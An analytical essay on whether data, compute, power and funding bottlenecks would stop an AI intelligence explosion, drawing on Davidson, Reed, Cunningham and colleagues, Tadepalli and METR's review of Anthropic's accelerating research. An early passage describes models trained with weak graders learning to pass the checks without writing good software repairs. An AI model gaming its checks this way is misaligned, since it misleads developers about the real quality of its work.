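AI companies already train models on synthetic data, meaning data produced by AI systems. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that checking a solution to a maths problem is easier than finding one. A model can therefore attempt many problems and keep the solutions that pass the check as training data for its successor.

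Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hard problems. If a check accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones, 92% of the accepted solutions are correct. If a weaker check accepts every correct solution and half of the wrong ones, only 18% are correct, which is little better than the 10% without a check.

The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because the rules determine who has won, but no such rule determines whether a business plan is good. Software lies somewhere in between. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. A model trained with such graders partly learns to pass their checks rather than to write good repairs.

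People still do much of the work of building these tasks and graders. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that a lack of human expertise holds the work back. For example, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, but there are few good ones to hire. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, so they evidently don't think their models can produce everything they need.

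### Better algorithms or better data

In 2025 the researcher Beren Millidge claimed that "most algorithmic progress is data progress" (quoted in Cunningham et al.). Better training data, like better algorithms, reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so the published estimates of r include the effects of both.

If Millidge is right, forecasts of a software-only explosion extend a trend that came largely from companies getting better at finding, filtering and buying data. Suppose half of each year's software progress had come from better data, and the data stopped improving. The same growth in research effort would produce half as much progress, and an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, well below the threshold for acceleration.

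It is far from certain that data will run short. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text was probably a one-off gain, but that companies could keep expanding the data they use in later stages of training, with AI doing more of the work. They also cite a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have. If so, better algorithms would relieve a data shortage. Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment with different combinations of algorithms and data could help decide between these views.

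### Davidson's reply

Davidson answers the data objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He thinks companies that run short of data might need more of the same kind, better examples of skills their data already cover, or examples of skills their data leave out.

He dismisses the first shortage for a software-only explosion, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. He accepts that the other two shortages would slow an explosion.

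To get high-quality training data, companies have mostly collected examples of skills that people already have. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Once AI is better than the experts, it has nobody left to copy. It would have to produce better examples than any it had seen, by thinking for longer or setting itself harder tasks, both of which use scarce computing power.

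Davidson calls the problem with missing skills a "paradigm tax". He expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to make up for slow learning with their numbers, speed and knowledge. They would understand the transformer from millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs. If they invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and a few papers of their own would not be enough to teach their successors. AI that matched people on existing methods could therefore fall behind them on methods it had invented, until it wrote a large body of teaching material or learned to manage with fewer examples.

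Davidson would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long. He argues that they wouldn't end the acceleration, because the handicap would be about the same at every stage. As a test of this argument, the table shows how many months each doubling of software takes in Eth and Davidson's toy model, in the version where each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last.

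| Doubling of efficiency | No data problem | Every doubling takes 50% more work | The extra work also compounds by 50% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Third | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Fifth | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Total | 6.1 | 9.2 | 19.2 |

As Davidson says, a constant handicap delays the explosion by half, and a growing one prevents it. His conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying constant, and his argument for that is weaker than his argument that AI could surpass the human level at all. Useful training examples might well get harder to write for each new generation. But he points out that in many fields data have been approaching the level of the best human experts for some time. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which he thinks plausible, the effect is probably small.

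Davidson concedes two points to the sceptics. He thinks a lack of data might significantly delay when AI automates AI research, because few records exist of skills such as choosing a good research question. He also says that algorithms that help only at large scale could halve r and so "very plausibly" block a software-only explosion, though he counts this as a shortage of computing power. In the Forethought podcast of November 2026, he still held that a lack of data would not stop such an explosion.

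### Learning every other job

Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more concerned with what happens outside AI research. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI gets good at the things it can practise.
2. For most jobs, the available text describes the work but doesn't record anyone doing it. Learning from this text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games.
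3. An AI that learns more efficiently gains nothing where no relevant data exist.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because success often depends on how customers, voters or rivals will react, and nobody knows that until they do.
5. AI can therefore become superhuman in most fields only after people have put it to work in them.

Coding is his main exception, since a program is itself text. He thinks an AI that improved itself in isolation would get better at its own tests but do badly in the world.

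Davidson replies that a learning algorithm transfers much better than the network it trains. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game. Engineers designed the transformer for language, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Automated researchers could therefore develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, and use it to learn one job after another. Davidson suggests that for each job, a thousand people could record their work for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience in that job.

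His examples are good evidence that a learning algorithm can be useful far from the field where it began. But each new field had plenty of data, or a simulator that could produce it, which is what Reed says most jobs lack. Davidson also doesn't discuss that, however many people take part, none of the pooled recordings covers more than four months. They would show how to process an invoice but not how a five-year drug programme turned out.

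The two also disagree about ordinary delays. Reed told Transformer that if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera, it would take months to collect enough recordings, and the first attempt to use them would fail. He said such setbacks would lengthen the takeoff by several years. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion. He admits that firms may refuse to share the data that give them their advantage, but expects them to share it once a competitor does.

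Reed's argument is weaker for AI research itself, because an AI company already owns the workplace where its systems would practise and can see the results. He replies that research also involves skills people have never written down, and that automated researchers may be bad at inventing new paradigms.

### Chips, electricity and money

A shortage of chips, power or money usually slows the growth of computing capacity but seldom takes away machines companies already have. So it hinders an intelligence explosion lasting months much less than one lasting years.

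Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If a chip shortage stretched the doubling time to 14 months, capacity would be 1.2 times its starting level after four months instead of 1.5 times, and about 20 times after five years instead of 380 times.

Opposition to new data centres works in the same way. According to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local resistance stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled projects worth 85 billion dollars over three years. That is a large sum even for companies that spend tens of billions on computing, but capacity has kept growing rapidly. A cancelled project removes capacity that would have opened later, and its developer may build elsewhere.

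Electricity would become a serious obstacle within a few years if AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year. Suppose AI data centres drew 30 gigawatts, and chips did 40% more work for the same electricity each year. Power demand would then grow about 2.4-fold a year, and in a little over three years it would reach roughly 480 gigawatts, the average power use of the whole United States today. Utilities could hardly build that much supply in that time. But existing data centres already have a power supply, and better software doesn't raise the power a chip draws.

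Money also runs out eventually. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If the industry earned 100 billion dollars this year and revenue kept tripling, in six and a half years its annual revenue would exceed what the world now produces in a year (about 120 trillion dollars). Basil Halperin, a co-author, describes the related risk for AI investment as "we run out of GDP". Over a few months, a company could instead move chips from serving customers to doing research, but its investors would have to tolerate the lost revenue.

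### How growth can pay for its own inputs

These calculations treat AI as a cost, but better AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that older technologies also had feedback loops. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ because it can take over a growing share of the work of developing the next generation of AI.

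Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out when several such loops add up to an explosion. A small example shows the idea. Let A be the level of software and K the stock of computing power, both 1 at the start, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^0.6 × K^b

dK/dt = K^0.6 × A^b

The exponent b measures how strongly A and K help each other grow. Because the equations are symmetric, A and K stay equal, and both follow dA/dt = A^p with p = 0.6 + b.

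| b | p | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they produce explosive growth if b is above 0.4. In general, the exponents form a matrix that shows how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. In this example the eigenvalue is 0.6 + b.

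The condition doesn't depend on how long anything takes. If building factories made the second equation ten times slower, the system would still explode, only later. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% of tasks in other sectors automated, it reached a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The explosion in Jones and Tonetti's model takes decades, so most of the disagreement is about how fast automation will spread.

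Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI companies by adding up three contributions, which must exceed 1 in total:

- the software loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI that improves algorithms again
- the loops in which AI's earnings pay for training compute and data
- the loops in which they pay for experiments and for running AI researchers

Their rough calibration implies about 0.6 for the first, so the other two, which they don't estimate, would have to supply 0.4. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, which suggests the loop through GDP is still weak. The loop through AI companies' own revenue is clearly running, though these companies' spending depends more on investors' expectations than on current sales, and those expectations could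 fall.

A company's revenue also buys fewer chips when all its rivals are growing, because they bid up the price until factories can make more. This loop therefore eases a shortage over years, as suppliers expand, but does little to ease one during an explosion that lasts months.

A slower intelligence explosion that depended on hardware would also change who benefits. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because it could happen inside a few data centres. An explosion that also needed new chips and factories would involve many countries and industries.

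### What intelligence can't hurry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with the sceptics that intelligence needs other things to work with. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists five factors that limit what it can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machinery take time to do things
- the need for data, which even a brilliant physicist can't deduce
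- intrinsic complexity, since some chaotic systems defy long-range prediction
- constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical trials and habits
- physical laws, such as the speed of light

The first is close to Kelly's objection to thinkism. Amodei answers that these limits loosen with time, because a clever AI could design experiments that no longer need live animals, or help improve how clinical trials work. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. This tenfold speed-up already accounts for bottlenecks, though he gives no calculation for it.

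The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products and from the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that products spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged buildings and working methods, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

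This is a strong argument against sudden economic change, and the survey of executives fits it. The argument is much weaker inside an AI company, which can adopt its own system as soon as it is ready and run experiments without permission from regulators or customers. Slow adoption elsewhere would affect the company indirectly, by reducing both the revenue that pays for its next chips and the real-world data that Reed thinks it needs.

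### AI that improves AI but little else

Cunningham and colleagues describe an explosion confined to AI research by separating narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. Narrow capability can accelerate even if broad capability does not, because other work may depend on data that better algorithms don't provide.

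Suppose broad capability C depends equally on algorithms A and real-world experience D, and that neither can easily replace the other:

1/C = ½ × (1/A + 1/D)

All three start at 1. If algorithms become a thousand times better while experience stays the same, C only doubles. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises C by 0.5% at the start but by 0.001% at the end. If experience also grows tenfold, C rises about 20-fold.

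Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include other tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and most programming, which have economic value of their own. They expect very uneven progress, with long-standing mathematical problems solved while messier fields lag.

They also describe how a narrow advance might suddenly become a broad one. A system that was only trying to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. It would then need far less experience for the same result, which in the formula would have the same effect as a jump in D. Davidson expects this to happen and Reed doubts it. How long an explosion would stay inside the laboratory therefore also depends on which of the two is right about data.

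### Smith on whether the explosion matters

The economist Noah Smith thinks the question gets too much attention. In a November 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, he accepts that a sudden leap to godlike AI would be enormously important, but argues that knowing whether it can happen would change little.

He reasons that if some level of ability sets off an explosion, AI will eventually reach that level. Halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He also thinks AI safety research couldn't keep up with an explosion.

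This part of the argument assumes an explosion with no serious bottleneck. If progress had to wait for new chips and power stations, it would be slower and easier to see, and governments would have places to intervene while it was under way. Extra years also seem more valuable than Smith allows. Cunningham and colleagues point out that faster progress leaves less time to put safeguards in place and can open large gaps in power between companies or countries that started out nearly equal.

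Smith's other point is harder to answer. He observes that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within fairly few years at the present steady pace. People would then face many of the same dangers even if progress had never sped up.

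Smith is also unsure what an explosion would do to the economy. An earlier Noahpinion post gives two explanations for why AI that is already very capable has changed so little: frictions such as poor governance, and diminishing returns to intelligence itself. In the November post, Smith argues that a technology typically has little effect on an industry until it is good enough to be worth adopting, and then changes that industry quickly. He cites research on electrification, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of slow change. Both views can be right, since each industry may change quickly once it starts while the economy as a whole takes decades. If so, smooth progress in AI could still change particular industries suddenly, and an explosion in AI research could have little effect on industries where AI was not yet worth using.

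## Measuring the feedback loop inside AI laboratories (2026)

By 2026 AI companies were using AI for so much of their research that economists could try to measure the feedback loop while it ran. Earlier estimates came from years when people did nearly all the work. The new estimates come from companies whose staff and computing power were growing, so they can't show what would happen if hardware were fixed. But they give some idea of how far the loop is from sustaining itself.

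### What each better model has to contribute

Cunningham and colleagues start from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts models' scores on many benchmarks onto a single scale. They calculate the strength of the software loop as a product:

loop strength = returns to research × research gain per index point × 6.5

If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in outside inputs.

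The returns to research are called r in the earlier growth models. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also grow roughly threefold, so r is about 1. The 6.5 comes from comparing AI models trained with different amounts of computing power. A model's score rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, or by 4.5 points when it doubles.

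Nobody has measured the research gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Anthropic's engineers estimated in a 2026 survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by only 48%, but it would have to double to keep up the pace.

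The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain was zero in February 2025 and rose steadily with each point to average 9%, it would now be about 17%. The same fourfold gain is therefore compatible with a loop that has just crossed the threshold.

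The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain a year, but the estimates they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The table keeps their other numbers the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per point | Loop strength if the real gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% | 1.18 |
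| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% | 0.64 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 15% | 0.56 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 18% | 0.47 |
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 42% | 0.21 |

The loop already sustains itself at the top of the range, but is almost five times too weak to do so at the bottom. Better data on the uplift from AI would not settle whether the loop sustains itself while this number remains so uncertain.

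Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the research gain from spending, which makes it easier to see where a shortage of experiments would enter the calculation. Older studies imply that one more index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies of a model. Multiplying that by the share of research money spent on running AI gives the gain per point. If the share is 10%, loop strength is only 0.1 to 0.2. If AI replaced all the human staff but experiments still took half the money, loop strength would be 0.5 to 1, so even full automation might not be enough. These figures are rough because they combine two studies of different tasks and older models.

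### How much AI helps researchers

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and employs two of the paper's nine authors, found lower figures in a May 2026 survey of technical workers elsewhere (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They put that second figure at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. A twofold gain over 16 index points would be about 4% a point, which would make the feedback loop half as strong as in Cunningham and colleagues' central estimates.

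Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

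Tests of what models can do are less subjective. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. An AI that is excellent at optimisation but poor at debugging would speed up research less than you would expect from its optimisation results, because researchers need both skills.

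### Tadepalli's two conditions

A single index does not show this kind of unevenness. Tadepalli criticises the usual growth models for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power).

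The table uses his formula with his central value of σ (0.61). It shows the company's total research effort as a multiple of what its human staff would do alone.

| AI labour, compared with human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, extra AI labour soon reaches the economists' weak-link ceiling, though the ceiling is higher here because staff move to the tasks AI can't do. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, teaching AI to do 99% of tasks instead of 90% achieves nothing, because the same computers have to do more kinds of work. An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to grow, and its speed depends on whichever grows more slowly.

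Tadepalli compares each with the growth of research staff, which he puts at about 2.4-fold a year. AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. In continuous growth rates, that gives efficiency returns of

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

where 1 is the threshold for acceleration.

No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. If people did 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them 4% and the next 1.6%. His central estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, well above the threshold.

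Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Different ranges would give different shares, and Tadepalli says that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. His efficiency figure pools four estimates, which would give returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10 if used separately. The lowest estimate counts only algorithms that work equally well at any scale, which may be the relevant ones if training runs can't get larger.

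The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He says his paper explains only how AI labour could contribute to an explosion. Both of his conditions could hold while AI researchers waited for a fixed number of machines to run their tests. If experiments complement research labour, they add a further condition, so the share of simulations that end in an explosion could only fall.

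Tadepalli's historical estimate also leaves out experiments. It compares efficiency only with staff growth, although computing power for experiments grew faster. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, as spending suggests, and grows 3.3-fold a year, his efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to about 0.85. The capability returns also fall, but only to about 2.7.

Two other simplifications in his model make an explosion look less likely than it might be. People always keep some of the tasks, so the model can't describe full automation. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it leaves out the possibility that better judgement would reduce the need for experiments.

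### Naam on real research tasks

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues' equation can produce Naam's figure with modest changes. The lowest estimate of algorithmic progress gives a loop strength of 0.21, and the estimate from spending gives 0.1 to 0.2 if a tenth of the money goes to running AI. The fourfold gain also applies to people's work, which is only part of what research needs. If labour supplies a third of research effort and σ is 1, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, and loop strength falls to 0.19. Naam therefore disagrees with Cunningham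 and colleagues less about how the loop works than their headline numbers suggest.

His main reason for expecting a weak loop is a record of actual research inside OpenAI. The company sorted tasks by how long a person would need and recorded how often its models finished them without help. The models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks of less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that were about 15 minutes long, and the length for July alone was similar.

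On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of three hours. Naam extrapolates from Epoch AI's index to about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long as OpenAI's own records show. He accepts that the benchmarks and the records cover different tasks. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer, while a researcher's request often depends on things the model has not been told.

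This is a serious problem for Tadepalli's capability estimate, which assumes that horizons in real research grow as fast as benchmark horizons. Given his other figures, the real horizon would have to double at least once every 15 months to meet the capability condition for an explosion. OpenAI's records can't rule that out, because at that speed the July horizon would be only about 15% longer than the seven-month average, and Naam's summary is too coarse to show such a difference. At the pace of METR's benchmark trend, it would be about 60% longer, so the records do count against growth that fast. Staff may also have given better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

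Naam still expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers. He thinks runaway improvement beyond that point would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from AI companies' spending. According to Smith's summary on Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but each further unit has cost more. They also estimate an economic model of the feedback loop and conclude from it that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

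Neither finding rules out an explosion. Progress can accelerate while ideas get harder to find, as in Eth and Davidson's toy model. The price of a unit of progress also depends on how progress is measured. On Epoch AI's index, each point takes about 17% more effective compute than the one before, so points would become more expensive even if every doubling of efficiency took the same effort. Garicano and Imas's evidence counts more against the idea that companies can keep up the present pace without spending much more.

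The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite. His case, as Smith quotes it, runs as follows:

1. AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever it could check its answers and practise thousands of times.
2. AI research has the same features, because researchers can test whether a change makes a model better.
3. Much of it also consists of combining known ideas and trying them persistently, which current AI does well in mathematics.
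4. AI works about ten times as fast as a person and never stops, so each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week.
5. Algorithms will therefore improve radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers.

Patel's argument is weakest where it compares how easily results can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a new architecture requires training a model, and the result may not hold at a larger scale. If a 100-hour research project consists of 90 hours of thought and ten hours of experiments, thinking 50 times as fast reduces the thought to under two hours but leaves the experiments unchanged, so the project goes about 8.5 times as fast. That speedup is still large enough to support Patel's case for radically faster progress, but it is well short of 50-fold.

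Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks such as making models cheaper to run, which can be tested quickly, and least with new architectures. They also cite a model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares research to picking apples. AI quickly picks all the apples it can reach, and its independent contributions then slow down until a better AI can reach higher. On this view, a burst of easy improvements would be poor evidence that the feedback loop could continue.

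### What the companies' figures measure

The companies publish several figures about their own use of AI, and the figures differ enormously because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Share of Anthropic's AI research in which Claude takes the lead, by the company's own ratings |
| 8-fold since 2024 | Lines of code that each Anthropic engineer adds to the company's software per day |
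| 100-fold in six months | Share of OpenAI's research compute that goes on running AI to write code |
| 12-fold in October 2026 | Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity with its best internal model |
| 1.9-fold since October 2025 | Pace at which Anthropic's models improve on its benchmark index, compared with before |

Only the last is a measure of AI progress. The others describe the work that goes into it.

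Anthropic produced the first figure, according to Tadepalli, by dividing its research into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the time staff spend on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. The figure is close to the share of tasks in his model, but he couldn't use it because Anthropic published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings. Naam notes that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work but completes none of it entirely on its own. As long as people have to supervise every task, they could limit the pace of research.

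The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa nevertheless argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, if coding is a third of a researcher's work, doing eight times as much of it doubles total output when σ is 1, but raises it by only about 40% when σ is 0.5.

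OpenAI's hundredfold increase mainly measures how much it is willing to pay. The share must have started below 1% to have grown a hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues take the growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to OpenAI's researchers. But AI labour adds to research effort as well as helping the company progress, so effort has been growing faster than they assume. If this use of AI accounted for 5% of research spending over those months, the same progress took more effort, and the returns to research would fall from 1 to about 0.73, while the threshold would rise from 15% to 21% a point.

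### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from a METR report published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that Anthropic gave METR access from mid-August to late October to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

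The central estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the increase in pace at 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic itself had published lower figures of at least 1.5 times in September and later about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

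METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI made the company's overall progress roughly 60% faster.

That is far less than the twelvefold gain that staff reported. METR regarded their answers as very weak evidence, because they came from quick Slack polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. The twelvefold figure could still be accurate and consistent with METR's estimate. If labour supplies a third of research effort and σ is 1, twelve times the labour makes software improve about 2.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and hardware for the rest, overall progress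 is then about 1.6 times as fast. This doesn't show that the staff were right, especially as the polls were about a new model while the index covers a year. But if computing power partly held research back, one would expect large gains for individual researchers and a modest one for the company.

METR warned that the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check and may overstate how much the models have improved. Epoch AI found a difference of this kind when it studied an earlier acceleration, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, but not on a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. At about the same time, companies had also begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so it is hard to say what caused the change. METR faced the same difficulty with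 the more recent acceleration, and also thought that the earlier pace it used as a baseline might have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own researchers disagreed about some of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR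 found Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is some reason to think METR wasn't simply repeating the company's view.

The result surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave an 8% chance. A doubling at one company by late 2026 doesn't meet that condition, but it makes those forecasts look cautious. It also makes one of Naam's arguments from September out of date, namely that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up.

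Mowshowitz concludes that a simple extrapolation could put AI that fully automates its own development less than a year away. METR's evidence doesn't establish that, because AI was mainly assisting human researchers, although METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more. A company that doubles its pace while adding computing power and staff also hasn't shown that it could keep accelerating without those additions.

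METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence of a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data serious enough to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the bottleneck objection inside an AI company, but METR said it had little confidence in the conclusion and had changed its understanding of the obstacles several times during the investigation. The finding also concerns a company that can still buy more chips. Even without a hard limit, research over the next year could go much more slowly than it would with unlimited experiments. Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks that would help outsiders estimate the size of this slowdown.
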